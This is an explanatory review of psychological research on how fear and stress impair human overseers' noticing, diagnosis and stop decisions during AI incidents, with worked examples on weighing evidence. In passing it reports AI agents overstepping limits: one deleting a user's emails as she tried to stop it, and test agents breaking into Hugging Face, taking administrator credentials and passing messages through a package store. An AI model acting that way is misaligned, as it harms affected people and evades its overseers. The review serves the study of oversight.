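# How operator fear and stress degrade human oversight during AI incidents

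## What does an overseer do in an AI incident, and what are fear and stress?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An AI incident occurs when an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits in a way that could lead to harm. The overseer then has to decide what to do, often quickly and with poor information, and sometimes while afraid. Summer Yue, for example, sent four messages in three minutes to an agent that was deleting emails, then ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (February 2026 post, reproduced in Willison, 2026).

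Psychologists have studied for decades how fear and stress affect judgement, but almost none of that work involves AI. Applying it to AI incidents requires a careful account of what overseers do and what the experiments measured.

### The three tasks of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, where intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision. For incidents, it helps to split monitoring into two tasks, noticing a problem and working out what is happening, because a person can see that something is wrong without understanding it. The third task is choosing whether to stop the system, limit what it can reach, wait, or escalate to someone with more knowledge or authority. Waiting counts as a choice because the system keeps running in the meantime.

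An overseer can do some of these tasks well and still fail at another. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier alert, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a store of software packages to exchange messages and move across the network. Although responders understood much of what was happening, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not attribute that judgement to fear, and people can misjudge a new kind of event without being afraid.

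*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions a person must meet to do these tasks well: causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer whose stop button does nothing lacks causal power, however calm they are. Stress mainly affects self-control, which in the paper includes being in the right state of mind and able to keep one's attention on the job. The paper gives the example of someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles and whose mind wanders out of boredom because nothing ever happens. Fear is roughly the opposite problem, and an on-call engineer may experience both boredom and fear in one night.

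Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone can halt or override the system before harm occurs, from slower oversight by developers, who watch for drift over days or weeks, and by compliance officers, who enforce law and contract. Real-time overseers are the first to deal with an incident. In a company, they are on-call engineers, security staff and the managers they wake up. Individual users of AI agents do the same job but don't fit the definition well. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight requires explicit assignment and training, and someone who gives an agent access to their home inbox has usually had neither. Overseers in a company may also join an incident at different times. The engineer who saw the first alert may have been working on the problem for an hour when the manager who can authorise a shutdown has known about it for only thirty seconds.

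### Misses and needless stops

If the choice is simply between stopping a system and letting it run, there are two ways to get it wrong.

| | The overseer stops the system | The overseer lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Correct stop | Miss |
| There is no real danger | Needless stop | Correct decision to carry on |

A false alarm is an alert with no real danger behind it. It leads to a needless stop only if someone shuts the system down in response. A miss can begin at any of the three tasks, since an overseer may fail to notice the danger, misread it, or understand it and hesitate. The 27 June decision counts as a miss because agents had obtained administrator credentials the day before, although responders did not find the evidence until 5 July.

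An overseer can make two errors: missing real danger and stopping needlessly. How ready they should be to stop depends on how much harm each error does. Those harms set a stopping threshold, which is the probability of real danger above which stopping does less harm, on average, than carrying on. Stress could impair the decision in two ways. It could shift a person's readiness to stop, leading to fewer misses and more needless stops, or the reverse. Or it could make real danger harder to tell from a false alarm, which would make both errors more common. A study has to count both errors to distinguish these effects.

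### Stress, fear, anxiety, time pressure and workload

Acute stress is the bodily and mental response to a demand or threat, and it lasts from minutes to about an hour or two. Rodrigues, Paiva and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Impact and Psychophysiological Effects of Stress Using a Biomonitoring Platform*, describe stress as an imbalance between the demands on a person and their ability to cope. Krugers and Joëls (2025), in *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner*, add that events provoke stress when people perceive them as unpredictable or uncontrollable. An AI agent acting outside its limits can easily be both.

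Fear is the emotional response to a perceived danger, though some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013) define fear as the response to an acute, predictable threat and anxiety as the response to a prolonged, unpredictable one. They write that the two differ in behaviour, brain activity and how drugs affect them. By this distinction, an overseer watching files disappear one by one feels something closer to fear, and one who spends an afternoon not knowing which passwords the agents have copied feels something closer to anxiety.

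Time pressure and workload are features of the task. Time pressure is a shortage of time to decide, and workload is the mental effort required. Either can cause stress, but a heavy workload doesn't always cause fear, and a person can be terrified while just waiting.

Experiments that vary workload and emotional stress separately find different effects. *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people did an easy and a hard memory task, both with and without social stress. Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the easy task to 91.1% on the hard one, and heart rate also changed with workload, whereas skin conductance (a measure of sweating) rose with stress. *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) reports a simulation of drone operations in which operators were put under strain either by higher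 mental demands or by negative feedback. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, changed with the level of strain in much the same way for both kinds, but the distress operators reported depended on the kind of strain.

A heart monitor alone could not show whether an on-call engineer was overloaded or upset by criticism. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) reports that workload and stress share many bodily signs, including changes in pupil size and skin temperature, but that researchers in the field emphasize the need to distinguish them. An experiment that halves the time allowed tests time pressure, and one that adds a second screen to watch tests workload. Neither is evidence about fear unless the experimenters checked that participants were afraid.

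### Fear of the event and fear of blame

An overseer may fear what the system is doing, or fear being blamed for a wrong decision, such as shutting down an expensive run over a false alarm or letting a dangerous one continue. Fear of the event should fade as the danger does, but fear of blame may be strongest when the danger is uncertain, because stopping the run would then look most foolish.

Being judged is itself a strong stressor. In *Peripheral Blood Leukocyte Subpopulation Changes in Reaction to an Acute Psychosocial Stressor*, Walther, Gideon and colleagues (2024) put 38 healthy young men through the Trier Social Stress Test. The test consists of three minutes of preparation, a five-minute mock job interview and five minutes of mental arithmetic, in front of an audience and with recording equipment running. Another 26 men spent the same length of time standing, talking about a pleasant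 topic and doing easier arithmetic, with nobody watching. Adrenaline rose in both groups, but more in the men facing the audience. Cortisol, a slower stress hormone, rose in those men and fell in the others.

The rise in cortisol and part of the rise in adrenaline therefore came from something other than standing up and talking. The comparison both removes the audience and makes the situation more controllable, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A mock interview also differs greatly from a review meeting about a cancelled training run. Still, the result makes it plausible that fear of blame could produce a full stress response in an overseer who is in no physical danger, as is normal for people who oversee AI.

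### The stress response, minute by minute

When the brain registers a threat, a small region of the hypothalamus sets off two systems. The faster one, the sympathetic nervous system, makes the inner part of the adrenal glands release adrenaline. Noradrenaline rises in both body and brain, and heart rate and blood pressure climb. *Interoception and stress* (2015) reports that these substances are released and take effect within seconds. In the slower system, hormones carry the signal from the hypothalamus to the pituitary gland and then to the outer part of the adrenals, which secretes cortisol. Cortisol typically peaks 15 to 30 minutes after the stress begins and declines slowly over the next half hour, according to *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner* (Bendahan, Goette and colleagues, 2016).

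*Predicting acute stress recovery* (2025) followed 248 people through the Trier test. Heart rate and blood pressure peaked during the speech. Cortisol peaked about ten minutes after the test ended, but only in some participants, and in the rest it fell gradually throughout. Bendahan and colleagues found a similar split, in which 45% of stressed participants met the criterion for a cortisol response, as did 18% of unstressed ones. Two engineers on the same incident call may therefore be in quite different physical states.

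Krugers and Joëls connect the two waves to two phases of thinking. Within about 15 minutes of the stressor, people become more vigilant, pay more attention to striking information, and fall back on simple strategies and habits, while their higher cognitive functions weaken. After more than an hour, this pattern reverses and flexible, goal-directed thinking improves. Much of the evidence for the underlying mechanism comes from male animals, although behavioural and brain-imaging studies in people broadly agree with it. However, *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation* (2023) reports that stimulating both hormone systems in healthy men did not change how engaged the relevant brain networks were.

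If the phases are real, it matters when a decision is made. Bendahan and colleagues tested this on 352 people. Each participant stated the lowest chance of winning 20 Swiss francs that they would accept instead of a certain 10 francs, so a higher figure meant more caution. Different groups answered immediately after the stressor, or 20 or 45 minutes after it began. Stressed participants accepted worse odds than unstressed ones immediately after the stressor. The gap then closed, and the researchers interpreted the trend as a shift towards caution by 45 minutes. Unstressed participants' answers hardly differed across the three times.

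There are good reasons to doubt the direction of that result. The people who answered last had also just been through a second round of stress, a flaw that Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier experiment by Pabst and colleagues found the opposite order, with caution first and riskier choices 28 minutes in, perhaps because its game involved losses as well as gains. Shutting down an AI system is mostly a choice between losses. Timing also doesn't matter in every kind of decision. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (2024) cites a study in which people preferred smaller, sooner rewards 15 minutes after receiving a drug that stimulates the cortisol system, but not later. However, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that acute stress did not affect this preference. It seems safe to conclude only that a finding from one point in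 the first hour may not hold at another.

AI incidents vary widely in how long they last. Yue's four messages would all have fallen in the adrenaline phase, before cortisol could peak. At OpenAI, the alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. If the alert frightened anyone, the resulting cortisol would have peaked and subsided hours before the stop, though each new discovery in between could have set off another response.

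### How laboratories induce stress

The Trier test causes stress by combining judgement by others with a lack of control. The panel shows no reaction, and in the version Rodrigues and colleagues used, participants counted down from 1022 in thirteens and had to start again after a mistake. The test probably comes closer to fear of blame than the other common methods of inducing stress.

*Stress and long-term memory retrieval* (2020) describes the cold pressor test, in which participants hold a hand in water at 0 to 3 °C for one to three minutes, and a variant in which the experimenter also films them. The cold pressor test is quick and cheap, but it produces weaker cortisol and mood responses than the Trier test, and some of the bodily reaction is simply to pain and cold.

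Threat of shock comes closer to fear of the event. Experimenters attach electrodes to the participant's arm or wrist, set the current to a level the participant finds unpleasant but tolerable, and warn that shocks may come at any time. The participant then works on a task through alternating periods of threat and safety. Experimenters deliver few shocks. *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* (2016) used six across nine blocks of threat. The method's main advantage is that experimenters can observe performance during the threat itself. Robinson and colleagues point out that when the task follows the stressor, it can be unclear whether the results reflect anxiety or recovery from it.

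In all three, unlike in an emergency, the threat is unrelated to the task. Participants in the 2016 shock experiment knew that the shocks did not depend on how well they performed. An overseer's decision may be the only thing that ends the danger, which could focus the overseer's effort as easily as it could cause panic. The harm in an AI incident also tends to fall on other people, and it can unfold over hours. Ethical limits keep laboratory stress mild, so finding no effect in the laboratory does not rule out an effect in a severe incident.

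Another weakness is that most participants are students or young volunteers with no experience of emergencies. In a partial exception, Rodrigues and colleagues tested 11 Portuguese air traffic controllers, with 13 to 32 years in the job, on a letter-identification task before and after the Trier test. After the stress, the controllers responded faster and made more errors. This is consistent with stress leading skilled people to put speed ahead of accuracy, but the sample was tiny. Also, no unstressed group did the task twice, so practice could account for the speed and fatigue for some of the errors.

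## What does acute stress do to attention and memory?

In Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, air traffic controllers only had to identify letters. An overseer in an AI incident has to follow several screens, remember what each one showed a minute ago, and give up an explanation when it doesn't fit a new log. Psychologists test these abilities separately, and stress seems to affect some more than others.

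### Attentional narrowing

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that as people become more aroused, meaning more alert and physically keyed up, they use fewer cues, losing those least central to the task first. This helps on a simple task, where most of those cues are distractions. A complex task requires many cues at once, so people soon start to lose information they need. By this account, fear might help someone who only has to watch a single error count, but it would make it harder to trace how an agent obtained a password, which requires combining access logs, messages and network traffic.

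*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) applies the idea to computer security. An alarming phishing email could make its reader concentrate so hard on the text that they overlook a suspicious address or a warning at the edge of the screen. Narrowed attention can also be useful, and *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* gives the example of a parachutist concentrating fully during a jump.

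Easterbrook's claim doesn't specify which cues people still notice under stress. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues, 2026) describes two rival answers. On one view, stressed people focus on whatever matters most for the task and filter out the rest. On the other, stress uses up mental resources, so people notice only striking information, whether or not it matters. If the first view is right, a frightened overseer facing many simultaneous alerts could still pick out the one log entry that shows an agent using stolen credentials. If the second is right, the overseer may miss that entry and attend to the most conspicuous alerts instead.

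Experiments have found that acute stress can either help or hurt people's ability to ignore distractions. Chajut and Algom found in 2003 that stress made people better at the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself. Sänger and colleagues found in 2014 that stress made people more distractible. In *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*, 50 younger and 50 older adults tried to identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters, once after the Trier test and once without it, and stress lowered their accuracy overall. Shields, Rivers and Ramey (2019) add that the studies behind the standard view that stress narrows attention used relatively severe stressors, so that view may not apply to milder, everyday stress. A routine alert at the end of a shift probably doesn't narrow an operator's attention much.

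### Working memory and flexible thinking

The best-known summary of the laboratory evidence is a meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*. They pooled 51 studies, with 2,486 participants in total, that compared people under stress with people who were not. Their measure, g, is the difference between the average scores with and without stress, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. A negative g means that stress made performance worse.

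| Ability | What it involves | Studies | Effect of stress (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and updating it | 34 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between rules or ways of thinking | 6 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | 16 | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back an automatic action | 6 | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

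These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a g of −0.20 means that the two curves overlap by about 92%. A randomly chosen unstressed person would have better working memory than a randomly chosen stressed person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nobody could detect a difference that small by watching one engineer on one night.

The effect varied a good deal around this average. Stress reduced working memory by 0.30 standard deviations when the task placed a heavy load on it, for example when participants had to compare each item with the one three places back. With lighter loads the effect was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas also graded stressors from 0, such as a stressful video, to 4, such as an hour as a mock prisoner of war, with the Trier test at 3. The impairment of working memory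 grew by about 0.13 with each step up the scale. Studies that controlled better for medication, illness and other confounding factors also found larger effects. For the best-controlled studies with a heavy load, the estimate was −0.52. With an effect of that size, the scores of stressed and unstressed people overlap by about 80%, and a randomly chosen unstressed person outscores a randomly chosen stressed person 64 times in 100.

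Working out what a misbehaving AI system is doing places a heavy load on memory, so the larger figures are probably the better guide to that part of an overseer's job. Extending the severity scale to real emergencies would be rash, because the few studies at its top end used stressors such as 90 minutes of induced hypothermia, and cold can impair thinking without causing fear.

Cortisol doesn't explain the results well. Groups with a larger cortisol response did not show a larger drop in working memory, and cortisol pills, which often raise cortisol levels far more than stress does, caused no overall impairment. The timing also fits poorly with Krugers and Joëls's view that flexible thinking improves after an hour or so, because in the meta-analysis stress impaired working memory more as the delay before testing grew.

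Later studies have found less consistent effects. *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023), a systematic review, describes a wide range of results, including no effect, and links the differences to the time since the stressor. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, place the greatest impairment in the first ten minutes and after 25 minutes. In their own experiment, however, stress did not affect working memory, although cortisol had risen by 14 minutes. Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, pooled studies of people with an average age of at least 60 and found, if anything, a slight improvement in working memory (0.16, interval −0.01 to 0.33).

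Stress may impair attention even when the stressor is not present. Hunter and Shields (2024), in *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory*, asked 282 people to write about either an unresolved stressful experience or the events of the previous day. Those who wrote about the stressful experience did worse at spotting changes in a display, mainly because they paid less attention to the task. An overseer who keeps thinking about how a decision will look later might lose attention in the same way.

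The evidence that acute stress impairs cognitive flexibility is weaker than its effect size suggests, because it comes from six studies with 280 participants. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement under stress, and Weckesser and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no effect on task-switching. It is too early to conclude that frightened overseers can't change their minds.

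According to Mikneviciute and colleagues, stress in young adults usually improves long-term memory for recent experiences but makes it harder to recall things learned earlier. During an incident, a frightened engineer may struggle to remember the recovery steps from last spring's drill, but later remember the incident itself very well.

### The dispute over inhibition

The most surprising and most contested result in the meta-analysis was that stress improved response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. In a commentary, Dang (2017) objected to how Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas had classified the tasks. Four studies used a test in which people respond quickly to most items but must hold back when a rare target appears. Shields and colleagues classified this test as a measure of ignoring distraction, but classified a nearly identical test as a measure of response inhibition. When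 Dang moved the four studies to the response inhibition category, the improvement fell from 0.30 to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29.

Dang also removed tasks that did not seem to measure inhibition, such as repeating a string of digits. That left four studies of cognitive inhibition, two of them doubtful. Dang concluded that the effect of stress on either kind of inhibition was still unknown.

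Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the classification followed earlier research. Other critics, Roos and colleagues, questioned including the Stroop task and Chajut and Algom's study, which had the largest sample in its category. Shields and Yonelinas, in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, repeated the analysis without each in turn. The improvement shrank to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant without the Stroop studies. It was 0.20 and still significant without Chajut and Algom's study. Neither reanalysis reclassified the four studies that Dang had complained about. Dang seems to be right about those, since participants in both tests have to do the same thing.

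Newer evidence has added to the doubt about how acute stress affects the ability to stop a response. Weckesser and colleagues tested 303 healthy men, with an average age of 25, in two sessions a week apart. In one session the men alternated between ice water, as in the cold pressor test, and hard mental arithmetic, as in the Trier test. In the other they had warm water and easy counting. In one of the tasks that followed, they had to respond quickly to each item but cancel the response if a stop signal appeared. After stress they cancelled successfully less often and took longer to do it, especially 40 to 80 minutes later. *EEG Evidence of Acute Stress Enhancing Inhibition Control by Increasing Attention* reports the opposite. Weckesser and colleagues' trial carries more weight because of its size, but it tested only young men, and other groups could well respond differently.

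Response inhibition is the ability to stop oneself from acting, whereas shutting down an AI system is an action someone has to start. An engineer who has approved forty harmless requests from an agent and is about to approve the forty-first needs response inhibition to hold back. If Weckesser and colleagues are right, stress would make this harder.

Their trial also included a test with two tasks at once. Stress partly prevented the usual decline in efficiency over the session, but the men became worse at prioritizing the right task. On an incident call, someone might similarly answer every message promptly but fail to answer the urgent one first.

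### Falling back on habit

The psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf have argued that stress makes people rely more on habit and less on goal-directed action. Goal-directed action means choosing an action for the result it will bring now, while habit means repeating what has worked before in a similar situation, even if the result has changed. An example could be the card-sorting tests in the flexibility studies, where the sorting rule changes without warning and some participants keep applying the old one.

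In *Performance Under Stress*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2018) describe evidence from Margittai and colleagues, who raised people's cortisol with a drug and found that they gave more intuitive answers to puzzles where the intuitive answer is wrong. Simonovic and colleagues' own experiment used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large rewards but carry even larger penalties, while the other two pay less but produce a net gain over time. Players have to discover this for themselves.

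The researchers told some of their 76 students that a camera would film them and that they would have to give a speech afterwards. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Both groups did badly in the first round of 20 draws. By the second round, the unstressed students were drawing more good cards than bad ones, but the stressed students did not do so until the fifth. In that last round, the unstressed group drew an average of 13 more good cards than bad ones, and the stressed group drew an average of two more. The stressed students looked at the bad decks for longer and took longer to realise that they were bad.

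The stressed students had the evidence in front of them but were slow to learn from it, whereas premature closure means settling on an answer before examining the evidence. An overseer who was similarly slow to learn might keep restarting a faulty agent because restarting it used to work.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. The two groups' total scores differed by about 1.8 standard deviations, nine times the average effect on working memory in the meta-analysis. Effects this large in small studies often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The stressed students also expected to give a speech about their experience, and some may have been composing it while they played. If so, distraction rather than a shift to habit could explain part of the result.

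If stress strengthens habits, its effect on oversight depends on which habits people have. Most alerts are false alarms, and an overseer who has dismissed hundreds of them may dismiss the next one more readily under stress. Someone who has practised every month how to cut off a system's access might do that instead. No study in this literature has tested either prediction on people who oversee AI.

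### Startle, surprise and Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never completed the recovery, which begins with lowering the nose.

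Attentional narrowing could explain why trained pilots did not act on a loud warning, but so could distrust of instruments that had just failed or a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. We can't tell from the accident alone how much each contributed, so it isn't proof that fear stops people hearing alarms.

Sudden events can cause both startle and surprise, and surprise is probably the bigger problem in AI incidents. Startle is a reflex, a jump at a loud noise or a flash, and it passes quickly. A phone alarm at three in the morning will startle an on-call engineer. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expected and what happened, and it can last until they find an explanation that fits. A model that sends messages through a channel nobody knew it could use will surprise the engineer, perhaps for hours, without startling them.

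Professional training doesn't prevent a stress response. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 21 pilots the Trier test, which includes a mock interview, and gave another 21 a mild version. Anxiety, heart rate and cortisol were all higher in the pilots who took the full test. But the test involves no sudden malfunction, so we can learn little from it about how pilots handle startle.

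### The inverted-U curve

A popular graph shows performance rising with arousal to a peak and then falling, forming an upside-down U. It is usually called the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment in which two psychologists used electric shocks to train mice. Many people take it to mean that a little stress helps an operator perform better, while a lot of stress severely impairs performance.

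Easterbrook's account would produce such a curve, since people would stop noticing distractions first and useful cues later. Mikneviciute and colleagues also cite some direct support from studies in which both very low and very high cortisol went with poorer thinking. The meta-analysis fits part of the idea, because stress did more harm when memory load was high.

Other results don't fit the inverted-U curve well. Working memory got steadily worse as stressors became more severe, with no sign that mild ones helped, although the analysis looked only for a straight-line trend and could have missed a peak. Weckesser and colleagues also gave some participants 10 mg of hydrocortisone, a dose that typically raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does, and gave others a drug that prolongs the action of noradrenaline. If either hormone determined a person's position on the curve, adding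 more of it to a stressful experience should have pushed them past the peak and worsened their performance, but neither drug changed the effect of stress.

The deeper problem is that most experiments compare only stress with no stress, so the curve can fit any result. Researchers can explain an improvement by placing participants to the left of the peak, and a decline by placing them to the right. A proper test needs at least three levels of arousal on the same task. Without one, a manager can't use the curve to decide whether an on-call team needs to be calmer or more alert.

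### Challenge and threat

Performance under stress may depend on how people judge the situation as well as on how aroused they are. According to the biopsychosocial model of challenge and threat, people under pressure weigh the demands of a task against their resources, such as skill, knowledge and support from others. They enter a state of challenge if they think they can cope, and a state of threat if the demands seem too great. The heart beats faster in both states, but in challenge it pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax, while in threat the vessels tighten and cortisol prolongs the response. The model predicts that people perform better in a state of challenge.

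Hase, Nietschke and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies with 7,418 participants, mostly in settings such as sport and education. People in a state of challenge performed slightly better. In the more reliable studies, people's own ratings of demands and resources correlated with performance at 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance. Physical measures were weaker predictors. The amount of blood the heart pumped did not predict performance at a statistically significant level, and neither did the tightness of the blood vessels when the reviewers counted only the more reliable studies.

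Most of this evidence is correlational, and skill could explain much of it, because good engineers have reason to feel confident and also tend to do better. Experiments that try to change whether people feel challenged or threatened give conflicting results. McGreary and colleagues gave young elite cricketers instructions designed to produce either challenge or threat. All ten in the challenge group then completed a batting task, but only one of ten in the threat group did. Behnke and colleagues, who published their plan before collecting data, trained esports players for two weeks to see stress more positively, and found no relationship between challenge or threat and performance.

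In another experiment in the review, one closer to an overseer's situation, Chen and Qu found that people felt more threatened when a task was framed in terms of what they could lose instead of what they could gain, and that their working memory then got worse. A shutdown decision is mostly a choice between losses, so instructions that mention only the losses from a needless stop could add to the threat, although Chen and Qu did not test anything like a shutdown.

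## Do frightened people check their explanations less well?

An overseer who sees an AI agent behaving oddly can usually think of more than one explanation. The agent may have stolen a password, or it may be running a test that a colleague approved but forgot to announce. To find out which is true, the overseer has to keep both explanations in mind, look for evidence that tells them apart, and revise their view by the right amount. Fear could interfere with any of these steps. Experiments on how frightened people search for evidence and revise their beliefs seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different things.

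### Evidence that tells explanations apart

A clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. If breaches and approved tests are equally likely to produce heavy network traffic, heavy traffic doesn't help tell them apart. A login with a password that nobody gave the agent is much better evidence, because approved tests rarely involve one. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it in a breach divided by the chance of seeing it without one.

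The explanations also have to be ones that can't both be true. "This is part of a test" and "this is dangerous" can both be true, as they were when OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of June 2026. Finding out where the activity came from therefore doesn't establish whether it is harmful.

An example with invented figures shows how much a good clue can matter. Suppose 5% of alerts of a certain kind come from real breaches, so the odds of a breach are 1 to 19. The overseer finds a run of failed logins, which appears in 60% of breaches and 20% of harmless cases. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the overseer should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. The overseer then finds a login with a password that nobody gave the agent. If such a login appears in 80% of breaches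 and 5% of harmless cases, the ratio is 16, and the odds rise to 48 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

The same sums are easier to follow as counts. Out of 10,000 such alerts (again, all invented):

| What the overseer has found | Real breaches | Harmless cases | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Failed logins | 300 | 1,900 | 14% |
| Failed logins and an unissued password | 240 | 95 | 72% |
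| Failed logins, but no unissued password | 60 | 1,805 | 3% |

If the stopping threshold is 30%, an overseer who looks only at the failed logins will let all 2,200 of those runs continue, including 300 breaches. One who also checks for the password will stop 335 runs, catching 240 of the breaches but stopping the other 95 runs needlessly. If the threshold is 10%, the first overseer will stop all 2,200 runs, 1,900 of them needlessly, while the second will still stop only 335 and miss 60 breaches. Checking for the second clue therefore helps both bold and cautious overseers, but it takes time, during which a real breach continues.

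More evidence doesn't help an overseer choose between two explanations if both predict it equally well. After the failed logins, an overseer could confirm that traffic is heavy, that the agent is running many processes and that the servers are warm, and the chance of a breach would still be 14%. The overseer could mistake this for a thorough investigation. Counting one clue twice is worse, because it makes the overseer more confident without any new evidence. If two dashboards display the same failed logins and the overseer treats them as separate clues, the estimate rises to 32%.

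### Answering before seeing all the options

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether people under stress stop considering alternatives too soon. Keinan gave 101 undergraduates, 59 women and 42 men aged 20 to 40, multiple-choice analogies on a computer. One might ask which word relates to "foot" as "glove" relates to "hand". Some students worked under a threat of electric shock that they could control, some under a threat they could not control, and some under no threat. They could all take as long as they liked.

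The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had considered every option, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Having control over the threat made no difference. NASA (2015) describes the students' early answers as premature closure in a review of research relevant to pilots in emergencies. The students' search patterns also correlated with whether they answered correctly, although weaker students might search and answer badly for other reasons.

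The experiment's main strength is that nobody had a deadline. As NASA points out, earlier studies with similar results typically created stress through time pressure, and people short of time have a good reason to skip options. Keinan's students had no such reason, unless they were hurrying to get away from the shocks, as a frightened overseer might hurry to escape a stressful situation. The main weakness is that the computer supplied the options, one of which was correct. An overseer has to think of the explanations first, and the experiment didn't test whether fear makes that harder.

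*The impact of semantic distance and induced stress on analogical reasoning* reports a related result with a milder stressor. Some participants counted backwards from 1,000 in thirteens while an experimenter told them to go faster, and others counted up from zero. The stressed group then judged analogies less accurately, mainly because they accepted more false ones. We would expect this if they settled for answers that looked about right, but the experiment did not record how they reached their answers.

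A hasty search can work better than a careful one. In a 2004 review for NASA, Staal describes an experiment by Driskell, Copper and Moran in which people who scanned the options rapidly and haphazardly did better than people who worked through them carefully. Time pressure made the careful strategy worse but not the hasty one. NASA also cites research on firefighters and emergency doctors, who often choose well within moments because they recognise a situation they have seen before. If an engineer has dealt with the same harmless alert fifty times, the first explanation that comes to mind is probably correct. Trusting that first explanation is much riskier when an agent behaves in a new way, because the engineer has no similar case to remember.

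People under pressure can also search for too much information. Staal describes a naval simulation in which participants had to decide whether submarines were friendly or hostile, and could use some of their time to get a sensor reading or a consultant's opinion. They gathered more information than was worth the time, and preferred the consultant to the sensor. In a follow-up, this preference grew as time pressure and workload increased. Neither experiment tested fear, but they suggest that a busy overseer might ask a colleague what is going on instead of reading the logs. That saves effort, but if the colleague has settled on the wrong explanation, the overseer will adopt it too.

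### Taking in bad news

*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues, 2018) reports a more encouraging finding about how frightened people handle evidence than Keinan's result might suggest. The study tested whether a threat changes people's normal tendency to revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. The researchers told 19 people in London that at the end of the session they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic, on camera and in front of a panel. Another 16 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. The speech never took place, but the first group expected it throughout the task.

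Participants estimated their chances of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimated again. Someone who guessed 20% and then saw 30% received bad news. The researchers measured how closely the size of each person's revisions matched the size of their original errors.

The unthreatened group responded more closely to good news than to bad. The threatened group responded to both about equally, because it took more account of bad news than the unthreatened group did and no less of good. The two groups remembered the figures equally well, so memory doesn't explain the difference. However, the groups were small, and the threatened group happened to be more anxious even before hearing about the speech, but the researchers adjusted for this.

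A second experiment used 28 firefighters in Colorado, who did the task online at their stations between calls. Those who felt more anxious showed less of the usual preference for good news, with a correlation of −0.51. This makes the laboratory result more believable, but it can't show that anxiety was the cause, because the researchers did not vary the threat. The firefighters were also waiting for an emergency, as on-call engineers do for most of a shift, rather than responding to one.

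Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) used the same threat of a speech in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, but with a task closer to an overseer's. Participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory. Each factory's main product made up 60% of its output, so each item was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. After seeing four more telephones than televisions, a participant could be about 84% sure of being in the telephone factory. Being in one factory won them points and being in the other lost them points, whatever they answered. They also earned points for a correct judgement, and they could watch for as long as they wanted.

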